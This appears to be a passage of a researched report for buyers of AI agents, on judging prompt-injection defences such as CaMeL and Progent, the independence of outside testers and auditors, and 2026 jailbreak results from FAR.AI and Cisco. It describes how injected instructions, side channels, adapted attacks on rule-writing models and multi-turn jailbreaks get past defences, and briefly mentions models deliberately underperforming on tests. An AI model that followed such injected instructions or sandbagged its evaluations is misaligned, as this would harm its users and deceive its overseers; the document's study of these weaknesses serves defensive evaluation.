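But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the amount is right. The hidden instruction might get the quarantined model to return £2,000 instead of £200, and Dana would receive the wrong figure. The LaunchSafe researchers note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude harms that consist only of text, such as a misleading summary. If the office manager had asked the agent to pay the invoice, the sum and the account number would both have come from an untrusted message. CaMeL can ask her to confirm such a payment, but the protection then depends on whether she notices that the invoice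 is false.

CaMeL also assumes that the whole request is the user's own. If the office manager pastes in a paragraph from a website, CaMeL treats the paragraph as trusted, like the rest of the request. It also needs somebody to have written a correct policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that firms with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

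A program can also leak information without breaking any rule. If it makes one harmless web request per unpaid invoice, whoever runs the website can count the invoices. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this kind, known as side channels, in their own system.

### How much work it can still do

According to the LaunchSafe researchers, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same model without a defence, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended model. Tallam and Miller give the completion rate as 67%, possibly from a different version or model. Their figure deserves less weight because they cite an unrelated paper for CaMeL.

 

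*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which is about using CaMeL with several agents at once, calls its cost in usefulness comparatively modest on AgentDojo.

However, an agent can complete nearly all of AgentDojo's tasks with a plan made in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, and they wrote 60 new tasks that all do. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the agent completed 53% of the new tasks undefended, 7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. With CaMeL, the other three models in the main comparison also completed none. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks.

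CaMeL's 0% completion rate follows almost directly from its design. It writes its program before it reads any untrusted data, and Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need a change of plan. A buyer therefore can't use the result to estimate what share of her own tasks would fail. Several of the researchers had also built DRIFT, a rival defence that completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o. They thought Meta SecAlign struck the best balance, completing 55% and letting through 9% of attacks. But they used a fixed attack, and Meta SecAlign had already failed Nasr and colleagues' adaptive test.

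CaMeL suits the office manager's request about the plumber's invoice, but not "Deal with whatever came in overnight", because the right steps for that request depend on what the messages say. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that such requests are also the most dangerous. Against an undefended agent using GPT-4o mini, a fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request. So the tasks that CaMeL can't do include many that an agent shouldn't do unsupervised. The office manager could estimate how much work she would lose with CaMeL by listing the next fifty tasks she would give the agent and counting those she couldn't plan without opening an email.

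### How an outsider can check the claim

An outsider can start with the policy, which is usually much easier to understand than a model. If the rule for the email tool allows any recipient, the system may enforce it perfectly and still send the inbox to a stranger. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, because its guarantee depends on the policies being correct and complete, and people easily get them wrong. A sensible reader would first check the rules for sending, paying, deleting and sharing, and then what happens to an action that no rule covers.

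The code shows whether every action passes through the check. Progent says that its version for existing products, which sits between the agent and its outside tools, can't protect tools built into the agent. If a firm installed this version, any rules it wrote for those built-in tools would have no effect, however good they were.

The firm needs to check the assumptions against its own set-up. Somebody has to decide which data counts as trusted, and the LaunchSafe researchers say that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. One forgotten label could therefore undo the protection without producing an error.

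Finally, the outsider can try a few forbidden actions with harmless data. If the agent emails a made-up invoice to an address the policy excludes, the claim is false. Herley's asymmetry favours claims like this one, which a single observation can refute.

Checking a full mathematical proof is much harder. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) mentions that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, took a week to understand one well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Most buyers would have to rely on someone else's assessment.

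### When the proof holds and the system fails

The proof that took Pierce a week concerned seL4, the small core of an operating system. In separate work on the same system, researchers proved that it prevented information flows its policy forbade. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that small timing differences in processors could reveal secrets anyway. The proof didn't cover timing, though nobody had found a mistake in it.

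Böhme also describes two designs for protecting sensitive code on small devices, both with proofs of security. Bognar and colleagues identified nine assumptions behind them, including that all components use the same key size, and showed how to attack the systems through each one. In another case, the most widely used implementation of SHA-3, a highly regarded method for computing digital fingerprints of data, had an ordinary programming error, separate from the mathematics, that let attackers run their own code.

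CaMeL could fail in all these ways. Its side channels resemble the timing problem in seL4, a wrong label would break an assumption, and a bug in the interpreter would be like the error in SHA-3. Guarantees are still useful because, unlike a low attack success rate, they give testers a list of places to look.

Some apparent gaps in a defence are attacks it doesn't claim to prevent. *RTBAS* (2025) reports that a defence based on labels stopped every exploit on AgentDojo that violated the policy, with less than a 2% loss of usefulness. An attack that the policy permits wouldn't count. Progent's designers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Their reasoning was reasonable, since booking a hotel was part of the task, but a firm whose agent chooses suppliers might care a lot about that kind of manipulation.

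### Five designs and a repeated test

The LaunchSafe researchers compared five out-of-band defences in June 2026, relying on the designers' own descriptions. One of them, FORGE, checks each action against rules written in a logic language.

| | What it enforces | Role of a language model in the check | Works with an existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A fixed program and labels on data | Writes the program before seeing untrusted data | No |
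| FIDES | Labels on data | None | No |
| Progent | Rules for each use of a tool | Writes and updates the rules | Yes |
| RTBAS | Labels on data | Helps decide which labels apply | Partly |
| FORGE | Rules for each action | None | Yes |

Their main criticism is that the headline results for these systems come from static tests, which had earlier made in-band defences look strong. The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that all the evidence is static, because Progent's designers had tried adaptive attacks, as the main text acknowledges. But the researchers were right that nobody had tested the whole group with a standard, independent adaptive test.

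Ma and colleagues had a language model revise its attacks over six rounds. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate against the filter PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0%, while against Progent it was 7.7%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested overall, but it lost the most usefulness on four of the five models. The attacking model wasn't told which defence it faced, so its attacks were easier to withstand than those of someone who had read the design. Members of the team had helped to build three of the ten defences, including PIGuard.

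The LaunchSafe researchers ran an adaptive test on Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took eight tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo, paired each task with every attack goal in the same part, and ran the study three times. They designed the adapted attack to make the rule-writing model treat the harmful action as a routine part of the job.

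| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

These rates are close to the 0.5% to 4.2% that the researchers say Progent's designers found with their own adaptive attacks on GPT-4o. But the adapted attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, as the researchers suggest. The low rate could therefore be due to either a weak attack or a strong defence. The results varied little between runs, but every run used the same 24 tasks, so this consistency is almost no evidence of how the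 defence would perform on other tasks.

The workspace results are the most relevant to an inbox agent, but they don't show whether Progent improves security, because the small model didn't follow the injections even without a defence, perhaps because it was mostly reading and summarising. Progent cut the share of workspace tasks the model completed from 56.3% to 28.5%. Shi and colleagues had reported little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so a better rule-writer might avoid much of this drop. Across the study, Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

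The researchers conclude that Progent's "deterministic gate" held, but they didn't quite test that, because they left Progent free to widen its rules. If the language model writing the rules had been fooled, it could have authorised the attack, and the gate would have let it through. Shi and colleagues' best-known result, a fall in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, also comes from a setting that approved every rule change. Both results mostly measure how hard it was to trick a language model into writing bad rules. When Shi and colleagues had a careful person review the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval.

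The LaunchSafe paper hasn't been through peer review, and the company builds its own products on the same approach. But the researchers acknowledge that they tried one kind of attack on one defence, and they name the obvious next test, an attack that uses only actions the agent already has permission to take.

### Using design and test scores together

A good design reduces what a buyer has to learn from tests. If the agent has no way to send money, the buyer doesn't need an attack success rate for payments. She still needs test results for whatever the design leaves to a model's or a person's judgement, such as how often a language model writes rules that are too broad or staff approve a bad request. She also needs to know how much ordinary work gets done.

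Judging a defence by its design works only if the buyer can see the design. Researchers can inspect and run Progent because its designers released the code, but a buyer of a closed product usually gets only a description. OpenAI's account of Safe Url, for example, gives the mechanism's purpose but not its rules. A customer can try a few cases, but she can't check whether every route out of the conversation passes through the mechanism, or whether a recent update added a new route, so to her an architecture diagram on the vendor's website is another vendor claim.

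She can ask the vendor for the default policy, a list of the tools it covers and the results of an outside code review. She can also set some limits in systems the vendor doesn't control. If her email provider lets her create an account that can save drafts but not send them, the agent can't send anything through that account, regardless of what its vendor has disclosed.

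## How independent are third-party tests?

A buyer who can't inspect a closed product can look for tests by someone other than the vendor. The largest American developers usually mention a few such tests in their system cards and often call them "independent" or "external". But a tester can be independent of a developer in one way and depend on it in another. A government institute, for instance, takes no money from the developer but needs its permission to test an unreleased model.

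### What "independent" can mean

The office manager could break the question of independence into parts: who paid for the test, who chose what to test and how, what the testers could see, who could delay or edit their report, and what else the testers sell. A single test may do well on some of these and badly on others.

When Google had outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it paid them and let them choose their own methods. Google's staff then rated how harmful the results were and wrote the reports, and Google didn't name the testers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published these details in December 2025. Google's role in rating the results matters because a different judge can produce a very different attack success rate.

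Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that its testers could publish their results without the company's approval once a model was released. But the tester it named was an academy under China's industry ministry, which may have its own reasons for withholding results.

What the outsiders tested also matters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.7 before release for hacking ability and for signs that it might pursue aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-5.5 to the British institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several private organisations, mainly to test its abilities in biology and hacking and its tendency to deceive. Meta had two companies test whether Muse Spark resisted harmful requests and jailbreaks. Most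 of these tests were about what a model could help a criminal do, or whether it might mislead people, rather than whether a stranger's email could take it over, so even the independent results are little help in judging whether an agent that reads email is secure.

The table shows the usual arrangement for each type of tester, though individual contracts vary.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the test | Access | Who can hold back results | What else the tester sells |
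|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The developer | Both, by agreement | Often a version before release, sometimes without safeguards | The developer | Testing for other developers |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Mostly the institute | Similar, sometimes with the model's reasoning | The institute and, before release, the developer | Nothing |
| Non-profit evaluator | Donors, sometimes the developer | Mostly the evaluator | Whatever the developer allows | The developer, before release | Usually nothing |
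| Public competition | Sponsors, often developers | The organiser sets goals, entrants choose attacks | Not much more than a customer has | The organiser and sponsors | Depends on the organiser |
| Rival developer | The rival | The rival | Whatever the two companies agree | Both companies | A competing model |
| Security vendor | The vendor | The vendor | A customer's | The vendor | Protection against the attacks it finds |

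Security vendors have the most freedom to publish. Cisco didn't need a developer's permission to report that attacks spread over several messages got through leading models. But it sells products for stopping attacks, so it gains from alarming results, and this conflict of interest can make a model look worse than it is. Rival developers have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But when OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's models in 2025, each knew the other was writing a report about it, which may have led both to soften their criticism.

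### What developers ask outsiders to do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside testing into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an industry body of developers, so its report is also vendor guidance, but it describes the limits of each function fairly frankly.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. For example, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. To confirm this, outsiders could rerun some of the scenarios, examine whether the scenarios resemble real attacks, or read Anthropic's whole argument and judge whether the result supports its conclusion. But reruns require a nearly identical model and full documentation, and their results vary by chance. Outsiders who review only the method can't catch mistakes that appear when someone runs the test.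 Those who review the argument rely on documents that describe how the system is meant to operate, which may differ from how it actually operates.

In robustness tests, outsiders use their own methods, which may include attacks on the safeguards. Of the three types, this is the closest to the adaptive re-tests by Nasr and colleagues, and the most useful to a buyer. But the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and the Frontier Model Forum says few people have both this skill and knowledge of the relevant field. Its report on third parties adds that a developer's own staff can do some of this work if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) don't accept internal audit teams as independent enough to give credible assurance.

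Supplementation means outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra labour. A bank's fraud investigator might help Anthropic design realistic false invoices for a test of its agents. The test would probably improve, but nobody outside Anthropic would have checked the result. When developers thank "external experts" in a system card, they may be referring only to this kind of help.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar division. Outside laboratories run their own tests on early versions of a model. Specialists use the model for realistic tasks in their field and report in surveys how much it helped. In some cases, outsiders review OpenAI's methods instead of testing the model.

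OpenAI chose a review of this kind for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models. Anyone can retrain such a model, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its staff retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then checked whether it reached the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Over several weeks, outside reviewers received the results and details of the method, and sent back recommendations. OpenAI says that it changed the final procedure in response, and that it published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

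OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and expertise to repeat such an experiment. That seems right, and a published list of rejected advice is more than most developers offer. But the reviewers were judging material that OpenAI had given them, so they could point out a weak argument or a missing experiment but would have struggled to notice a programming error or a result they hadn't been shown.

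The argument also doesn't apply to every defence. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computing power, but sending hostile messages to an inbox agent mostly takes an account and time. A developer that offers only a review of its methods for injection defences would therefore need a different justification.

### Who can hold back a result

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which few developers do. Under one excerpt, testers may use their work for research and academic publication if they first submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". Both the terms of the agreement and the testers' own work count as OpenAI's confidential information, including anything the testers discovered by using an unreleased model.

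OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. However, the excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so the company could apparently refuse to approve a tester's report that was accurate and harmless to security but embarrassing. This isn't evidence that it has done so, but readers see only the reports OpenAI approved and can't tell whether there were others.

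Another excerpt exempts results obtained on publicly available versions of a model. The Future of Life Institute likewise reported in 2025 that testers could publish without OpenAI's approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model. The restriction therefore falls mainly on tests before release, when testers learn the most because they may have models without safeguards and can sometimes read the model's reasoning.

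Developers usually control how a system card summarises an outside tester's findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows its summaries to the testers to confirm the facts, but has the final say on what goes into the card. Anthropic wrote its own summaries of what outsiders had found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the tester has published a separate report, a buyer should read that first.

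### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues want developers to undergo something closer to a financial audit, in which outsiders examine confidential information and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. They define four AI Assurance Levels, and auditors take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they can still miss |
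|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
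| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | New methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 audits for all leading models and Level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They guess, with "very high uncertainty", that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they thought that Level 2 could be ready by mid-year but that Levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

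The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for judging vendors' claims. At Level 1, auditors might report finding no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of testing, but they accept most of what the company tells them. At Level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can then catch a company that selected its most flattering results, which readers of a system card cannot do.

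Brundage and colleagues describe Level 1 as the peak of current practice, and most outside testing falls short of it. They found that most testers could use the model only as an ordinary user would, through its programming interface. Developers usually gave them a few weeks at most, and often only days. The contracts were confidential, and some system cards didn't name the testers. Neither developers nor testers usually published a substantial threat model. Some developers changed a model during testing, or substituted a weaker version when their computers were overloaded, without telling the testers.

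Outsiders also seldom check a developer's own tests. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of nine developers' internal tests for dangerous capabilities in their flagship models, and found none. METR did, however, review a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw the unredacted text, so it could say whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first Level 1 audits.

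Even a good audit of Anthropic might not cover the office manager's agent. The proposal deals with companies that train leading models or substantially extend their abilities, and it leaves out firms that merely build products on them. It also warns that an audit can become outdated when a company gives the system a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes the instructions it runs under. (Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, and would presumably gain if developers had to hire auditors.)

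### Does it matter who pays?

OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors payment in money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This rules out the most direct form of bias, but testers who want another contract or early access to the next model may still soften their conclusions, perhaps without noticing. Brundage and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how well other ways of paying auditors work. The best evidence on payment comes from outside AI.

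Companies that make drugs and medical devices fund many of the studies of their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that had compared groups of these studies with others. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

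The usual checks for bias didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients to treatments, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But a company can run a careful trial and still get a flattering result by choosing a comparison that favours its drug, such as a weak competitor or a dose that suits its own product. Sponsored studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their results.

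These comparisons weren't randomised, so part of the gap may exist because companies sponsor trials of products that are already likely to work. The 27% figure also can't be used to adjust an AI vendor's attack success rate, because the review compared how often studies were favourable, not how large their errors were. And many of the sponsored studies resemble a vendor's own tests more than tests by a paid outsider. But the bias probably runs in the same direction for AI. The AI equivalent of a weak competitor is a weak attack, and a test can use one while following its procedure perfectly. Drug companies generally have to register their trials in advance, while AI developers mostly don't, which leaves them more room to choose. Simula's complaint about a reassuring headline above a worse result in Anthropic's card suggests that the warning about conclusions also applies to AI.

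Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of auditors' incentives in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to commission pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years, in which auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other people remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

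Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less.

The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence than the Cochrane review because it randomised the plants and studied outsiders hired by the company they check, as in much of AI testing. But the researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment, random assignment or the repeated measurements. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish the plants, so an accurate reading could seriously harm the customer. AI testers have more to lose from a public mistake, since there are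 few of them and other researchers may test the same model. I expect them to invent results far less often than the Gujarat auditors did, and the bigger problem to be testers choosing attacks that suit the developer.

The repeated measurements would be the easiest part to copy. A developer could let a second team rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of a model, and publish both results. Testers who knew this might happen would have a reason to be careful, whoever was paying them.

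### Gray Swan's several roles

Gray Swan has several roles, so it is hard to say how much to rely on its results for models such as Claude Opus 5. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translation of an American article, describes these roles.

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Gray Swan in 2023. It tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, and 11 system cards mention it. The company runs competitions on its website, the Arena, in which about 15,000 people try to make models misbehave. It uses their findings to train two products. Shade attacks systems automatically to find weaknesses, and Cygnal is a filter that blocks harmful responses and unauthorised tool use.

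According to Forbes, most of Gray Swan's revenue comes from the leading developers. OpenAI became its first customer within a month of the company's launch. In 2024 Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that OpenAI grew out of. He chairs the safety and security committee that oversees major releases, so he helps oversee whether OpenAI releases models that it has paid Gray Swan to test.

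Gray Swan's incentives conflict. It wants to keep the developers as customers, which gives it a reason to be lenient with their models. It also has a reason to show that models are unsafe without extra protection, because it sells Cygnal. These incentives may not cancel out, since they may affect different publications, with leniency more likely in tests that developers pay for and alarm more likely in sales presentations.

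In a well-known precedent from accounting, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditing strictly apart from other services and preventing auditors from depending on one customer for a large part of their income. They concede that the limit, typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees in other industries, may have to be higher in AI, where there are so few customers.

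There is no sign that Gray Swan has softened its results. Its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time with a hundred tries, which is unflattering to a customer. Because Gray Swan had an incentive to report a lower number, this result deserves more trust than a clean one from the same tester would.

I'd be more careful with evidence for Cygnal. If Gray Swan tested the filter on attacks from the Arena, it would be using the kind of attack the filter was trained on. Forbes quotes a researcher at the software company Snowflake who praises Gray Swan's protection against subtle attacks, but Snowflake's investment arm took part in Gray Swan's latest funding round. People who are very good at breaking other people's models can also overestimate their own defences. Both of Gray Swan's founders helped invent Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks that Nasr and colleagues later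 beat every time.

The competitions have a different weakness, which is that entrants may have little financial reason to work hard on any one target. One entrant, who had started for fun, told Forbes that he had earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year, or less than $10 each. Large numbers of entrants make up for some of this, but a criminal who hopes to get a £20,000 invoice approved may work much harder on a single target.

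### Expertise is scarce and access needs cooperation

Strict rules on independence could leave very few people to do the testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations that specialise in testing the safety of leading models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Many experts own shares in the developers, often because they used to work there. If auditors had to exclude all of them, or make them wait years before taking part, they would lose some of the people who best understand the systems.

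Testers also need the developers' help. Some of those who worked with OpenAI could read a model's reasoning, which nobody with an ordinary account can do, and look for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on a test. An outsider who refuses all cooperation may be entirely independent and still miss the main problem. Developers also have sound security reasons to check a report before publication.

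A shortage of experts is a good reason to use testers who have conflicts of interest, but not to conceal the conflicts. A developer can disclose who paid for the tests, what access the testers had and whether it asked for changes to the report, all without finding another expert. It could also require its approval only for security details and trade secrets, and let the testers publish if it hasn't replied within a month. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, while other team members could own some if they disclose them. People who recently worked for the company could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

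Privileged access matters less for testing an inbox agent. The attacker is a stranger who can't read the agent's reasoning either, so a team with a customer's account and permission to attack the agent could run a fairly realistic test. The team would find more if it knew how the defence worked, and the vendor could explain that without handing over the model.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring tests by outsiders. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harms, and must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. The code makes an exception for models that are similar in safety to one already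 assessed. It makes another for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, so the shortage of testers may excuse some developers.

Under the Illinois law SB 315, large developers of leading models must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the outcome, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must get unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

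These protections are useful, although the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. More importantly for a buyer, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal obligations, which centre on the developer's own safety framework. A developer could pass with a framework that doesn't cover prompt injection. California's registry of AI auditors will help people find out who does this work, but a listing won't show how good a particular test is.

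On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press's headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, seems a fair description.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company should see far more than those who get a few weeks of API access. But they will also depend on the company's cooperation every day, so buyers will need to know who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they can publish a bad result without the company's approval.

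## What have outside tests of current models and products found?

In 2026, outside testers found very large differences in how well leading models resisted attacks, but they ranked the models differently. Most of them tested jailbreaks, so they learned more about whether a model will help a criminal than about whether a stranger's email can take over an office manager's AI agent.

### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

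In the summer of 2026, the security nonprofit FAR.AI measured how easily someone could get the newest models from four developers to help with hacking, explosives, or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

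The team counted universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas. Each area had 72 requests, so an attack needed 54 successes. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If at least half succeeded, it tried the attack on 24 other requests, and it used the full set only if at least half of those succeeded too.

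| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | xAI | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The results for Grok and Gemini are hard to dispute. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, yet 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini. Grok 4.5 wasn't reliably safer than the older Grok 4.3. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas.

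The dollar figures include only what developers charge for using their models. An attacker would also need a toolkit like FAR.AI's and the time to run it, so the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating an attacker's budget.

An automated judge decided which attacks had worked. Staff labelled 600 responses by hand and found that it had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those rates applied throughout, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to count 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the real successes and had no false positives, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the 75% bar. The judge must do better on some attacks, since it found the ten for Grok 4.3. But its errors may partly explain why it found none for Grok 4.5 in biology, and they make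 FAR.AI's counts more likely to be too low than too high.

### What the two zeros mean

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well against known attacks, although the team screened them at a lower reasoning setting than the other two models, which usually makes a model easier to jailbreak. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either.

However, none of the attacks adapted to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that do, which query a model repeatedly, because they would have cost too much at this scale. They add that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test therefore omitted the attacks most likely to break Claude and GPT. Attacks of this kind had defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested, and FAR.AI's test can't rule out that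 they would defeat these two models too.

Even among fixed attacks, the sample was small. There are more than 100 million ways to combine the techniques, and zero successes in 1,000 random tries is compatible with about 0.3% of them, or some 300,000, being universal attacks. The expert's 500 attacks also failed, which makes so high a number less likely, because those attacks did far better than random ones against Grok and Gemini.

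The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost for someone who searches the way FAR.AI did. It is the same for every pairing of model and subject where the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, even though the cost formula depends on each model's price. It therefore seems to reflect the limits of the search more than anything about Claude or GPT. FAR.AI wrote in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that the failed search "puts the cost of finding one above $14,200 and rising", but an attacker with a better method might pay much less.

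FAR.AI presents resistance to these attacks as a minimum standard, and the results are best used that way. Other developers already block these attacks, so a model that fails is weaker than it needs to be, but one that passes may still be easy to jailbreak by other means. The test also can't confirm OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol already scored zero, the best possible result.

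### Cisco's test of 15 models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports two tests that Cisco ran on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 hostile prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker made 6,986 attempts across 1,456 conversations, almost five per conversation. Cisco calls some of these attacks prompt injection, but the office manager should count them as jailbreaks because the attacker was the user.

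Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. These five models show how much the order changed:

| | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Twelve models did worse in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, but Amazon's three did much better. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate despite a single-turn rate of about 34%. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, so the option of continuing shouldn't make a model safer. The two tests probably differed in other ways. For instance, they used different categories of content, so the multi-turn test may have included more requests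 that Amazon's models readily refuse.

The multi-turn rate is also a share of attempts, so a conversation in which the attacker fails four times and then succeeds counts as only 20%.

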